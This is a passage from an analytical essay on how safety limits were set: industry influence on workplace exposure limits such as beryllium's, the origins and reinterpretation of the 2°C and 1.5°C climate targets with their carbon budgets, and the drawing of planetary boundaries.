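Stokinger replied to the critics in 1988 that in more than 40 years there had been "no instance of serious health effects" where employers kept exposures at or below the TLVs. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, the limits had fallen from 100 ppm to 10 ppm for benzene and from 500 ppm to 5 ppm for vinyl chloride.

Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and former chairman of the committee, was harsher about his industry colleagues. In a 1975 letter to Stokinger, he complained that they often recommended a TLV "much above the action levels used in their own plants". In 1988 he hinted at "chicanery" by industry consultants. The 1975 letter is some of the best evidence of deliberate influence because it is an insider's account of what companies knew and recommended, but it contains no estimate of how many limits were affected.

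Paustenbach and colleagues give a more sympathetic account of the ACGIH committee. Its members were unpaid, gave more than 200 hours a year and meant the limits to be provisional, revised annually as colleagues pointed out mistakes. Industry consultants did much of the literature searching, and when complaints of undue influence led ACGIH to discourage their involvement around 1990, the committee lost help it could not easily replace. Paustenbach and colleagues believe the limits saved thousands of lives and that few if any workers suffered serious harm at exposures below them, although they accept that this is arguable for chemicals later found to cause cancer. They propose a permanent fund of at least $20 million. That would address the complaint about thin documentation, but not whether a manufacturer's employee should draft the limit for that manufacturer's product.

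ACGIH's early reforms included a conflict-of-interest policy, but according to Castleman and Ziem's 1994 paper, it amounted to an understanding that members who suspected they had a conflict would discuss it with the chairman. Members did not have to disclose their consulting income, even to ACGIH, and no rule stopped them from working on a client's chemical. Rappaport, by contrast, had credited ACGIH in 1993 with formal procedures against such conflicts. ACGIH also removed citations to unpublished company material from its documentation without reviewing the limits that had relied on that material, which made the companies' influence harder to see but did not reduce it.

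The procedure had become more open by 2016, when Arnold chaired ACGIH. Arnold and Illies describe how a subcommittee debates each draft, the full committee votes on it, the board reviews it and the public has a period to comment. The committee mainly uses peer-reviewed studies and, they write, no longer considers whether a limit is technically or economically feasible.

### Beryllium and the two-microgram limit

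Beryllium is a light, stiff metal used in nuclear weapons, aircraft parts and electronics. Breathing its dust can cause two diseases. Acute beryllium disease resembles pneumonia and follows heavy exposure. Chronic beryllium disease scars the lungs, cannot be reversed and may appear decades after exposure. For most of the past 75 years, the American limit for beryllium was 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³).

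The workplace limit for beryllium came from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme and bought most of the country's beryllium. Levels at one plant reached 4,000 µg/m³ in 1946, and the commission feared a scandal. Michaels and Monforton retell the story in *Beryllium's 'public relations problem'*, drawing on the memoirs of Merril Eisenbud, a commission hygienist. In 1948 Eisenbud shared a taxi to a planned laboratory with Willard Machle, a doctor advising the builders. The designers would want a figure to work to, so the two men agreed on 2 µg/m³ during the ride. People later called it the "taxicab standard".

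They had no study linking that concentration to disease. Stokinger later said that they had used a "crude analogy" with heavy metals such as lead, scaling the figure down because beryllium atoms are much lighter. *Ethical thinking in occupational and environmental medicine* instead describes the figure as Eisenbud's rough estimate of what plants could achieve quickly without disrupting production. Both accounts may be true, since a crude calculation leaves room to choose a convenient result. The commission had more evidence for its limit for the air outside its plants, 0.01 µg/m³. AIHA's *The Riddles of Beryllium* explains that investigators had found ten cases of chronic disease near a plant in Lorain, Ohio, but none caused by airborne beryllium more than three-quarters of a mile away, and had estimated the concentration at that distance.

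The commission adopted the workplace limit "tentatively" in 1949 and reviewed it every year for seven years before making it permanent. Acute disease virtually disappeared, so by that measure the limit was a great success. ACGIH used the same value, and OSHA made it law in 1971.

The chronic disease persisted. By 1975 a national registry listed at least 36 cases among people who had started work after 1949. At one scrap-metal plant, four workers fell ill although their exposure had consistently been below 2 µg/m³. Eisenbud and a colleague had already suspected by 1951 that the immune system was involved, because the severity of the disease did not correspond to the dose. In 1966 Stokinger wrote of "numerous cases" after "seemingly trivial concentrations", which is hard to reconcile with his later claim that no serious harm had occurred below any TLV.

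A blood test developed in the 1980s showed how common the problem was. It detects sensitisation, an immune reaction to beryllium that precedes the disease. Public Citizen's *Petition to OSHA to Lower Occupational Exposure to Beryllium* collects the results. Among the first 8,838 nuclear weapons workers screened, whose average exposure was about half the limit, 3.4% were sensitised and 1.2% had chronic disease. At a machining plant with a median exposure of 0.3 µg/m³, the figures were 9.4% and 5.5%. One worker there became ill after three months at about a hundredth of the limit. Measuring exposure as an eight-hour average may partly explain why people became ill below the limit, because an average can conceal short peaks, which Michaels and Monforton suspect trigger the disease in susceptible people.

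In 1975, long before these results, OSHA proposed halving the limit to 1 µg/m³, mainly because beryllium caused cancer in animals. NIOSH, the government's research institute for workplace safety, recommended 0.5. Brush Wellman, the main American producer, assembled a team of scientists to contest the proposal. An internal document from 1977 warned that the industry would eventually cease to be viable if regulators treated beryllium as a carcinogen. The Departments of Energy and Defense also objected, saying that a supply interruption would harm national security. OSHA never completed the rule. In 1987, two men working for Brush proposed that the company pay for a textbook on beryllium's safety and publish it through a university or medical group so that readers would find it credible.

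The case for capture here comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. OSHA's proposal provides a public-minded limit for comparison, the company's papers show its intent, and the stricter limit failed after heavy lobbying. But the government, the industry's most important customer, also had a reason to oppose the stricter limit, because its weapons programme stood to lose from it. In 2000 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson admitted that his department had worked with the industry to defeat the proposal and had put weapons production ahead of workers' health. Michaels is not a neutral historian of these events, since he directed the department's later effort to protect its workers and went on to head OSHA, but Richardson's admission supports his account.

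From January 2000 the Energy Department required its contractors to take protective measures at beryllium exposures of 0.2 µg/m³. There was still little evidence that this level was safe. Writing for Brush Wellman in *Evaluating Beryllium Exposure Data*, Kolanz (2006) pointed out that more than 91% of the workers in one study of disease had average exposures above 2 µg/m³, contrary to what the study's text implied. Rosenman, Reilly and colleagues (2006) replied in *Beryllium Exposure Data* with corrected figures for their study, which showed more disease below 2 µg/m³ than they had first reported. They found none below 0.2 µg/m³, but only three people in the study had exposures that low.

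OSHA cut the legal limit tenfold, to 0.2 µg/m³, in January 2017. By then the company, renamed Materion, had joined the steelworkers' union in proposing that figure. OSHA concluded that a significant risk would remain even at 0.2, but chose it because many workplaces could not feasibly go lower. Feasibility had probably influenced the old limit too, but this time OSHA acknowledged it and estimated the risk that workers would still face.

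### How the legal limits froze

Beryllium was unusual in getting a new limit at all. OSHA could adopt the 1968 list in one step only because Congress had given it a temporary shortcut. Once that expired, changing a limit meant a full rulemaking, with evidence, hearings and usually a lawsuit. ACGIH kept revising its list each year, and the two sets of limits diverged. For example, OSHA's limit for toluene, a common solvent, is still 200 ppm, although ACGIH had halved its own limit from 200 ppm to 100 by 1976, after volunteers at 200 ppm showed slower reactions and poorer coordination.

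In January 1989, in the last week of the Reagan administration, OSHA tried to update its exposure limits with a single rule covering 376 substances. It took about 350 of the new limits from ACGIH's 1987 list of TLVs. The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the rule, while NIOSH objected that 98 of the TLVs were too lax. Most of the changes would have made the law stricter, but Castleman and Ziem had warned that adopting the then-current list would loosen the limits for the two lead compounds whose TLVs had risen in 1968.

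Other industry groups challenged the rule in court as too strict, and unions challenged parts of it as too weak. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. Following the Supreme Court's 1980 ruling on benzene, it held that OSHA had to show for each substance that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that industry could meet the new limit. OSHA had instead assessed hundreds of chemicals in groups. The old limits, which had never had to meet that standard, came back into force.

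The court demanded evidence only for changes to the limits, which protected the existing limits, the ones with the least evidence behind them. Applying the same demand to those limits would have exposed many of the weaknesses that Roach and Rappaport found. In 2014 OSHA reported that 95% of its limits, which covered fewer than 500 chemicals, had not changed since 1971. It has since tightened the limits for silica and beryllium, but more than 90% of the old values are still in force in 2026.

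## How 2°C became the climate target and what it came to mean

A limit on one solvent protects people from a few recognisable injuries, while the 2°C target is a proxy for harms as different as heatwaves, rising seas, failed harvests and dying coral reefs. The target also has to work for nearly 200 governments, and no inspector can fine them.

### From a remark to a proposed limit

The 2°C figure goes back to William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale. In papers from 1975 and 1977, he observed that the climate was already near the warm end of its natural range and wrote that another two or three degrees would take it beyond anything in the past several hundred thousand years. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) reprints the passage, and Jaeger and Jaeger's *Three views of two degrees* (2010) calls it a marginal remark. Nordhaus was building a cost-benefit model and needed a reference case, so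 he paired a doubling of carbon dioxide with two degrees of warming. He measured warming from the temperature of his own day, so his figure would be a few tenths of a degree higher if measured from pre-industrial times.

Proposals for an actual limit came later. *2°C* (Cointe, Ravon and Guérin, 2011) traces the first international one to a 1987 meeting of climate advisers in Bellagio, Italy. In 1990 the Stockholm Environment Institute compared several possible measures, including sea level and carbon dioxide concentration, and gave two levels for temperature. It warned that warming beyond 1°C "may elicit rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" that could cause widespread damage to ecosystems, and it proposed 2°C as the limit for avoiding the worst effects. Two Dutch researchers, Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart, turned such levels into a traffic light that changed from green to amber at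 about 1°C and from amber to red at about 2°C, the level governments eventually adopted.

In 1992 governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which commits them to preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The convention does not specify how much warming is dangerous.

### The German council's arithmetic

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) offered an answer at the convention's first conference, in Berlin in 1995. In *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), WBGU first decided what people and nature could tolerate, then calculated the emissions that would stay within those limits. Most studies worked in the opposite direction, from emissions to warming. WBGU began from two principles, preserving Creation and avoiding unreasonable costs.

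To apply the first principle, the council looked at the recent geological past, which had shaped today's ecosystems. The global average had ranged from 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the warm period before it, about 125,000 years ago. The council widened this range by half a degree at each end. The upper end became the ceiling:

16.1°C + 0.5°C = 16.6°C

The average in 1995 was 15.3°C, which left room for another 1.3°C. The familiar figure appears when the comparison is with the pre-industrial average. Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, in *The Tolerable Windows Approach* (1999), who explain the method in detail, put that at 14.6°C:

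16.6°C − 14.6°C = 2.0°C

Each step involved a judgment. The council chose the geological past as its standard, although the past is a better guide to what forests can tolerate than to what cities can tolerate. People now have better technology than their ancestors, but there are also billions more of them to feed. The council also had to rely on a reconstruction of ancient temperatures, and took its figures from a 1987 work by the climatologist Christian-Dietrich Schönwiese.

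The half degree is the weakest step in the council's reasoning. The main text says the council added it as a precaution, while the appendix says the aim was to draw the range as generously as possible. The appendix better describes the effect, because the addition raised the ceiling from 1.5°C to 2°C, whereas a safety margin would have lowered it. Eight years later, WBGU (2003) gave another reason, that societies had become better at adapting. None of these reasons explains why the council added half a degree rather than a quarter of a degree or a whole one, so the size of the addition was arbitrary.

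The second principle produced a limit on the speed of warming. The council judged that societies could bear climate damage of at most 5% of the world's yearly output, and noted that West Germany was then transferring about 5% of national output to the East each year. Published estimates put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at only 1 to 2%, but they left out droughts, floods and storms. To allow for these, the council assumed that warming of 0.2°C per decade would cost about 5%. It called its assumptions about damage an "educated guess". The limit fell towards zero as the temperature approached the ceiling.

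Diplomats adopted the council's proposed temperature ceiling but never put its proposed limit on the rate of warming into a treaty. The world has already exceeded that rate limit, with human activity warming the planet by about 0.27°C per decade in the ten years to 2024.

The council was open about most of this. It described the exercise as a thought experiment, and Petschel-Held and colleagues write that the discussion included "a number of normative inputs as well as ad-hoc assumptions". Only the last half degree of the ceiling lacked a reason. The ceiling as a whole was not arbitrary under the definitions used here, because the council stated the value judgment behind it, which was that the climate should stay within the range in which present ecosystems developed.

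### Whose number was it?

In June 1996 the European Union's environment ministers declared that global average temperatures "should not exceed 2 degrees above pre-industrial level". They were the first political body to adopt the number. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, backed the declaration.

Accounts differ on who originated the target. Pielke's *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered* traces the Paris Agreement's target directly to the German council. Others credit Nordhaus, and journalists have often called the physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a member of the council, the father of the target. Cointe and colleagues conclude that it has no clear origin. In their account, the figure appeared in several places at nearly the same time, for different reasons, and was repeated until it became hard to avoid.

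Much of this disagreement disappears once the number, the method and the political decision are separated. Petschel-Held and colleagues credit an unnamed co-author with the idea of calculating backwards from tolerable climates to emissions, but the number was older. Cointe and colleagues are therefore right about 2°C itself, and Pielke is right that the council gave it its best-known derivation. The council started from a geological record, added a round half degree and arrived exactly at a figure already in circulation, which raises the suspicion that the expected answer influenced the calculation. Nothing in the council's statement shows that it did, but the choice of a half degree left room for it.

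The ministers' reasoning was looser than the council's. They paired 2°C with a carbon dioxide concentration below 550 parts per million, roughly double the pre-industrial level. But the best estimates at the time were that a doubling would eventually cause 2.5 to 3°C of warming, so a concentration just below 550 would probably still have pushed warming past 2°C. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, equated 2°C with about 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The scientists behind the planetary boundaries later chose 350, but the temperature limit stayed at 2°C throughout.

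The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set short-term emission cuts for rich countries but no temperature goal. The EU revived its target in 2005, and in 2008 American negotiators reportedly struck it from a draft statement that Merkel had proposed for a summit of the G8 group of large economies. At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, leaders endorsed the target in a non-binding accord, in which they recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The following year in Cancún, governments formally adopted it and added the words "above pre-industrial levels".

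The accord's wording overstated the agreement among scientists. The German council and several prominent researchers had argued for 2°C since the mid-1990s, but Geden (2013), in *Modifying the 2°C Target*, notes that only part of the scientific community promoted it and that no IPCC assessment report had explicitly argued for it. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, call the target a political decision that science informed. The accord presented a choice about acceptable risk as a scientific finding, just as the workplace limits had presented feasible levels as healthy ones. The countries that bore most of the risk were the first to object.

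### How 1.5°C came in

Low-lying island countries could be lost at 2°C of warming. By 2007, the Alliance of Small Island States had told the UN talks that 2°C was not strict enough, and in Copenhagen several Caribbean governments said that even 1.5°C would threaten their communities' survival. Archbishop Desmond Tutu pointed out there that a global average of 2°C would mean 3 to 3.5°C or more in Africa. More than 100 countries, over two-thirds of the convention's members, eventually favoured 1.5°C. High-income countries and a few large emerging economies, including China and Brazil, supported 2°C. The geographer Joni Seager argued that 2°C looked safe mainly to rich countries in temperate latitudes.

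As a concession to the objectors, governments at Cancún agreed to review the target between 2013 and 2015. For the review, they questioned IPCC authors and other specialists in a series of meetings called the structured expert dialogue. Delegates asked what difference half a degree would make, and the experts often could not tell them. Climate researchers had organised their work by emission scenario rather than temperature, and few had studied 1.5°C at all. The evidence was clearest for natural systems. Holding warming below 1.5°C might save about half of the world's coral reefs, keep some summer ice in the Arctic and hold the rise in sea level under a metre. For farming and human health, the experts could say that risks grew with temperature, but they could seldom say how much the half degree mattered.

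The dispute extended to the IPCC's graphics. At a meeting in Yokohama in 2014, governments were approving a diagram of climate risks with dotted lines at 2°C and 4°C. St Lucia and others asked for another at 1.5°C. Opponents replied that this would amount to recommending a policy, although the same objection applied to the 2°C line. The published diagram had none of the dotted lines.

The dialogue's final report, in 2015, rejected the idea that warming up to 2°C was safe. It recommended treating 2°C as a line to defend and said less warming would be better. That December, the Paris Agreement committed governments to holding warming "well below 2°C" and to "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. In this bargain, vulnerable countries got 1.5°C into a treaty, but only as a goal to strive for. Each government kept the right to set its own emission target. An accompanying decision stated that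 the treaty's article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation, a condition the United States had insisted on.

Governments asked the IPCC for a full report on 1.5°C only after this. The report, published in 2018, found that 70 to 90% of coral reefs would be lost at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. This strengthened the case against 2°C, but it also showed that the stricter limit would save far less coral than the experts had hoped a few years earlier, so neither limit marks a boundary between safe and dangerous warming.

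### Measured from when, and over how long?

None of the agreements defines "pre-industrial". The IPCC has used the term to mean 1750, but thermometer records are too sparse to give a global average before about 1850. Scientists therefore usually use the 1850 to 1900 average as the baseline, while WBGU used 1861 to 1890 in its 2003 report. Some warming had probably happened by then, so an earlier baseline could add up to 0.2°C to the total. Knutti and colleagues note that the choice also has political consequences, because it affects how much of historical emissions each country is responsible for.

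Baselines can also mislead without anyone intending it. In its 2001 report, the IPCC published a diagram of five kinds of climate risk, most of which turned red at about 2°C. The diagram measured warming from 1990, but the 2°C target is measured from pre-industrial times, when the world was more than half a degree cooler. The diagram's 2°C was therefore more than 2.5°C on the target's scale, though the matching numbers made it look like support for the target.

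The agreements also don't specify the period over which to average temperatures. A single year can be hot because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, citing the European climate service Copernicus, reports that 2024 was the first full year more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. The following year was just below 1.5°C. Most scientists read the Paris goals as referring to the long-term average, so neither year settles whether the world has broken the limit. The IPCC uses 20-year periods and dates a crossing to the middle of the period, so someone who waited for all the measurements would learn of it ten years late. Like the eight-hour average for beryllium, this average can conceal short peaks, but it also delays the warning.

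### The carbon budget

A temperature limit does not tell anyone how much to emit. The link is a relationship that climate scientists established around 2009:

warming from carbon dioxide ≈ a constant × all the carbon dioxide emitted so far

Warming is nearly proportional to cumulative emissions because opposing effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, but as emissions accumulate, the oceans absorb a smaller share of each tonne emitted and take up heat more slowly. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The relationship implies that warming stops only when net emissions reach zero, whatever temperature governments choose as the limit.

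It also turns a temperature limit into a budget. To find what remains, scientists subtract the warming so far and the further warming they expect from other pollutants, such as methane, then divide by the constant. For an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, the Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimated that 170 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2026. Multiplying back shows how little that is:

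0.17 trillion tonnes × 0.45°C per trillion tonnes ≈ 0.08°C

The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, so the budget would last four years. After the emissions of 2026, about 130 billion tonnes will be left, or three years' worth. The corresponding budget for 2°C was 1,055 billion tonnes, about 25 years' worth.

The budget for 1.5°C is now so small that its size depends mainly on definitions. If scientists revised their estimate of past warming upwards by 0.05°C, the budget would shrink by about 110 billion tonnes. Switching to a baseline 0.2°C cooler would cut it by several times its current size.

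The 2°C limit has changed much less than the emissions cuts thought necessary to meet it. In 1995 the German council (WBGU) thought it sufficient to cut emissions by about 1% a year for more than 150 years and to approach zero over several centuries. Petschel-Held and colleagues calculated that humanity could eventually release another 1,550 billion tonnes of carbon, equal to about 5,700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. WBGU's *Climate Protection as a World Citizen Movement* (2014) used the same 2°C limit and called for zero carbon dioxide from fossil fuels by 2070 at the latest. The requirement became stricter because the early model had ignored greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, climate science had improved, and two decades of rising emissions had used up much of the time available.

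### What chance of success?

The constant is uncertain, so every budget comes with a probability of staying within the limit. Neither Cancún nor Paris specified one. The IPCC's 2021 report shows what was at stake. These are its budgets from the start of 2020, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide:

| Chance of staying within the limit | Budget for 1.5°C | Budget for 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 900 | 2,300 |
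| 33% | 650 | 1,700 |
| 50% | 500 | 1,350 |
| 67% | 400 | 1,150 |
| 83% | 300 | 900 |

The figure of 900 appears twice. A government that planned around it could say it was aiming for 1.5°C, with about one chance in six of success, or for 2°C, with about five chances in six. The emissions and the expected damage would be the same. A temperature target therefore doesn't fully specify how much risk is tolerated unless it includes a probability. Researchers usually use 50% for 1.5°C and 67% for 2°C, both far below the chance of arriving safely that most people would accept for a flight.

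### Overshoot and return

It remains unclear whether the world may exceed the limit temporarily. Knutti and colleagues point out that a temperature target could mean a level never to exceed or a level to reach eventually. In 2015, they already thought the world was unlikely to meet a 1.5°C target without exceeding it first.

Lowering the temperature again would mean taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it. Removing a tonne has roughly the opposite effect of emitting one, so by the same constant, cooling the planet by 0.1°C would require removing about 220 billion tonnes, more than five years of current emissions. Thawing permafrost would release more gas in the meantime, increasing the amount to remove. Even if the temperature fell again, extinct species would not return, the seas would go on rising for centuries, and Greenland's ice sheet, once gone, might regrow only in a climate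 colder than today's.

Geden predicted in 2013 that politicians would find this reading attractive. He thought the 2°C target was clearly unrealistic and described three ways governments could modify it. They could adopt a weaker number, abandon numerical targets, or keep 2°C and reinterpret it, for instance as a benchmark that the world might pass temporarily. Either of the first two would be an embarrassing public retreat, and he expected the EU to prefer the third.

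That is roughly what has happened to 1.5°C. By late 2026 human activity has warmed the planet by a little over 1.4°C, based on an estimate of 1.36°C for 2024 and the current rate of increase. At this pace the long-term average will pass 1.5°C around 2030. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme said this was very likely to happen within a decade, and officials now speak of returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Defenders of this reading can say the Paris text never ruled it out. But many of those who fought for 1.5°C saw it as a level their countries could not survive exceeding, and no evidence has appeared that exceeding it temporarily is harmless. This change in the target's meaning follows from the failure to cut emissions, so by the definition used here it is drift, except where governments openly say they are accepting more risk.

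The relative standing of 2°C and 1.5°C has changed in the opposite direction, and more openly. At successive conferences after Paris, governments resolved to pursue 1.5°C, and in July 2025 the International Court of Justice concluded that it had become their primary temperature goal, even as the prospect of meeting it disappeared.

### The critics and their answers

In a 2014 *Nature* article, the political scientist David Victor and the oceanographer Charles Kennel urged governments to "ditch" the 2°C target. They thought it was unachievable and let politicians pretend to act. They also thought average surface temperature was a poor measure of the strain on the planet, because it had risen little since 1998 while the oceans, which absorb more than 90% of the extra heat, had kept warming. They proposed tracking a set of vital signs, including ocean heat content and carbon dioxide concentration.

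Knutti and colleagues also criticize the 2°C target, but they defend temperature as the control variable well against Victor and Kennel. They argue that a good measure should relate to the harm, have a long and accurate record, respond to human action in a way scientists understand, and be easy to explain. Ocean heat has a short and uncertain record, and it is a poor guide to conditions on land because the deep ocean lags the surface by centuries. Carbon dioxide concentration also has a drawback, because temperatures would keep rising for decades after it stabilized. Surface temperature meets most of the requirements, although it doesn't capture some dangers, such as the growing acidity of the oceans.

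They themselves object to the idea that 2°C marks the edge of safety. Averaged over the globe, most physical changes grow fairly steadily with warming up to about 4°C, with no natural threshold at 2°C. The damage grows faster than the temperature. Very hot days, for example, become about six times as common with 1°C of warming and more than twenty times as common with 2°C. Parts of the climate system may have tipping points, such as the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, but scientists know more about the consequences of crossing these than about where they lie. Experiments on cooperation suggest that such uncertainty makes collective action harder, which may help explain the appeal of a single firm number.

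Richard Betts, a scientist at Britain's Met Office, defends the target by comparing it to a speed limit, which authorities also set by judgment because a separate limit for every road and driver would be unworkable. This addresses the complaint that nothing special happens at 2°C. The comparison is weaker on fairness, because a speed limit mostly binds the people it protects, while the largest emitters are often not the countries in most danger. Knutti and colleagues ask whether using a global average means accepting that half the world will live dangerously.

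Geden argues that an obviously unattainable target can neither inspire people nor guide decisions. He adds that when governments missed the emission cuts the target implied, observers blamed a lack of political will and never re-examined the target. *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris* (2016) replies that holding warming to between 1.5 and 2°C was still possible, though only by transforming modern economies. Events have proved Geden right about 1.5°C without overshoot. The question is still open for 2°C, because the remaining carbon budget is tight but would last 25 years at current emissions.

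Pielke makes the sharpest attack on the number itself by repeating the German council's calculation with newer data. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the last warm period had been 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Pielke adds the council's half degree to the lower figure and gets a limit of 1°C, which the world has already passed. He concludes that the target is no longer connected to its scientific basis.

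But the upper figure gives 2°C again, and the middle of the range gives 1.5°C. So the revised evidence suggests that the council's ceiling was probably too high, but doesn't show that it should have been 1°C. Pielke is right that nobody recalculated the target when the evidence changed, but by then its defenders no longer relied on the original calculation. The German council had reaffirmed 2°C in 2003, arguing that studies of ecosystems, food and health pointed to a similar level. People can find better reasons for a limit after it is set, although those who already have a number in mind may be too quick to find evidence for it. Pielke would prefer a goal of ending the use of fossil fuels for energy. This differs less from the temperature target than he implies, since in 2014 the German council derived almost the same goal from the 2°C limit.

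### What the target achieved

*Three views of two degrees* describes three ways to understand the number: as the threshold of a catastrophe, as the best balance of costs and benefits, or as a focal point, an answer that many parties can settle on because each expects the others to. The evidence gives little support to the first view. The second would require agreement on how much a lost species or a submerged island is worth. The third fits the history best, and it explains why a partly conventional number lasted while better-justified ones did not.

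The 2°C target served as a focal point for policy, research and negotiation. The EU used it to derive a plan to cut emissions by 80 to 95% by 2050, and researchers could compare every country's pledges with a single emissions budget. The island states had a specific limit to argue against, and they probably could not have won a treaty commitment to something as vague as "less danger". Once scientists had found the link between warming and total emissions over time, any temperature limit implied a goal of net zero, which many governments have since written into law.

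The target's effect on emissions is much harder to establish. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections put warming by 2100 at 3 to 3.5°C. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme put it at 2.8°C under existing policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their pledges. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway because solar panels and batteries became much cheaper, though climate policies helped lower their prices. Yearly emissions are higher than they were in 1996, when the EU's ministers chose the 2°C target.

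A focal point works best when everyone gains by conforming, as with driving on the same side of the road. But a country that ignores 2°C saves money while others bear most of the damage. Knutti and colleagues therefore thought the argument over 1.5 or 2°C mattered less than it seemed, since both required the same immediate cuts. They wrote that governments needed to agree on "how to start, not where to end".

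## How planetary boundaries are drawn and redrawn

In 2009 a group of 29 scientists led by Johan Rockström, a Swedish environmental scientist, proposed limits for the planet as a whole. *A safe operating space for humanity* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) lists nine processes that the group thought keep the Earth stable, and gives numerical limits for seven of them. The 2°C target covers one of the nine, and the group wanted a single method for all of them.

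### The method, worked through for carbon dioxide

The method uses the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years since the last ice age, as its reference state. The climate was unusually steady, and people developed farming and cities during this time. The group reasoned that no other state is known to support large societies, so the safe course is to stay close to this one.

Researchers choose a control variable for each process and look for the level at which the process might leave its Holocene state. They seldom know exactly where this threshold lies, so they estimate a range, called the zone of uncertainty. They set the boundary at the cautious end of that range.

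For the climate, the main control variable was the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which stood at about 280 parts per million (ppm) before industry. The group relied heavily on a 2008 study led by James Hansen, a NASA climatologist who was also one of the 29. Hansen's reading of ancient climate records was that the planet had been largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell below about 450 ppm, give or take 100. The level at which today's ice sheets would eventually melt might therefore lie anywhere between 350 and 550 ppm, and the cautious end of that range became the boundary:

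450 ppm − 100 ppm = 350 ppm

The group gave two more reasons. Sea ice, glaciers and ice sheets were already shrinking at 387 ppm, the level at the time. And most climate models left out slow feedbacks, such as the loss of reflective ice, which might raise the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 3°C to 6°C. Warming rises with the logarithm of the concentration, so the two figures imply very different outcomes at 350 ppm:

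3°C × log₂(350 ÷ 280) ≈ 1.0°C

6°C × log₂(350 ÷ 280) ≈ 1.9°C

If the higher figure is right, even holding warming to 2°C in the very long run requires about 350 ppm. The argument from ancient ice now looks weaker, because later reconstructions suggest that Antarctica froze over at well above 550 ppm, and an ice sheet can survive at higher concentrations than the one at which it formed. Hansen had also published 350 ppm as a target the year before, so the number, like 2°C, was already in circulation when the method produced it.

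The group admitted that choosing a safe distance from a threshold involves "normative judgements", and described its own approach as conservative and risk-averse. Neither the group nor its successors have said what chance of losing the ice sheets they would accept. The successors have, however, renamed the range just beyond the boundary the "zone of increasing risk", which is followed by a high-risk zone. The new name refers to a danger that grows the further the boundary is exceeded, rather than to ignorance about where a threshold lies, as the old name did. Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues (2025) concede in *Planetary Health Check 2025*, the annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), that they cannot yet describe this increase precisely.

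The oceanographer Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 revision, compares a crossed boundary to high blood pressure, which raises the odds of a heart attack without guaranteeing one. The comparison fairly describes what a boundary means, but doctors set blood pressure limits by following many thousands of patients, while Earth scientists have only one planet to study.

Thompson (2026) notes in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* that carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm in 1987. That was 22 years before researchers set the boundary at that level. In 2015 they lowered the upper end of the zone of increasing risk from 550 to 450 ppm. The 2026 assessment gives a concentration of 426 ppm, which is still inside that zone. But it places the climate in the high-risk zone, according to Sangomla (2026) in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*.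 This is because of a second control variable, the total extra energy that human activity traps, which was 2.97 watts per square metre in 2025, above its high-risk line of 1.5.

### Where the crossings came from

*Planetary boundaries* (Steffen, Richardson and colleagues, 2015) and *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) revised the original paper. PIK has published annual Health Checks since 2024. The table compares the first boundaries with those that Sakschewski and colleagues used in 2025, but leaves out some second control variables.

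| Process | Boundary in 2009 | Boundary in 2025 | Latest value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 350 ppm of carbon dioxide | Same | 423 ppm |
| Loss of species | 10 extinctions a year per million species | Same | 100 to 1,000 |
| Land | At most 15% of ice-free land under crops | At least 75% of original forest left | 59% |
| Fresh water | 4,000 km³ consumed a year | River flow disturbed on at most 12.9% of land | 22.6% |
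| Nitrogen fixed for farming | 35 million tonnes a year | 62 million tonnes | 165 million tonnes |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation of at least 2.75 | At least 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Ozone layer | At least 276 Dobson units | At least 277 | 286 |
| Aerosols (airborne particles) | None | Difference between hemispheres of 0.10 | 0.063 |
| Chemical pollution | None | 0% released untested | No figure |

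Findlay, Feely and colleagues (2025), in *Ocean Acidification*, count three crossed boundaries in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023. Ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025, and the count was still seven in 2026. Each of the four additions came with a new control variable, a first attempt to quantify the boundary or a new baseline. None happened because a measured quantity passed a line that researchers had fixed beforehand, though the rising count can look like a planet deteriorating step by step.

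In 2009, researchers set the planetary boundary for land use at 15% of ice-free land converted to crops. Crops covered about 12%, so land use was within the limit. In 2015, the researchers switched to measuring the share of original forest still standing, because forests do more than fields to regulate the climate. They set the new boundary at a minimum of 75%. Only 62% was still standing, so land use now counted as having crossed its boundary.

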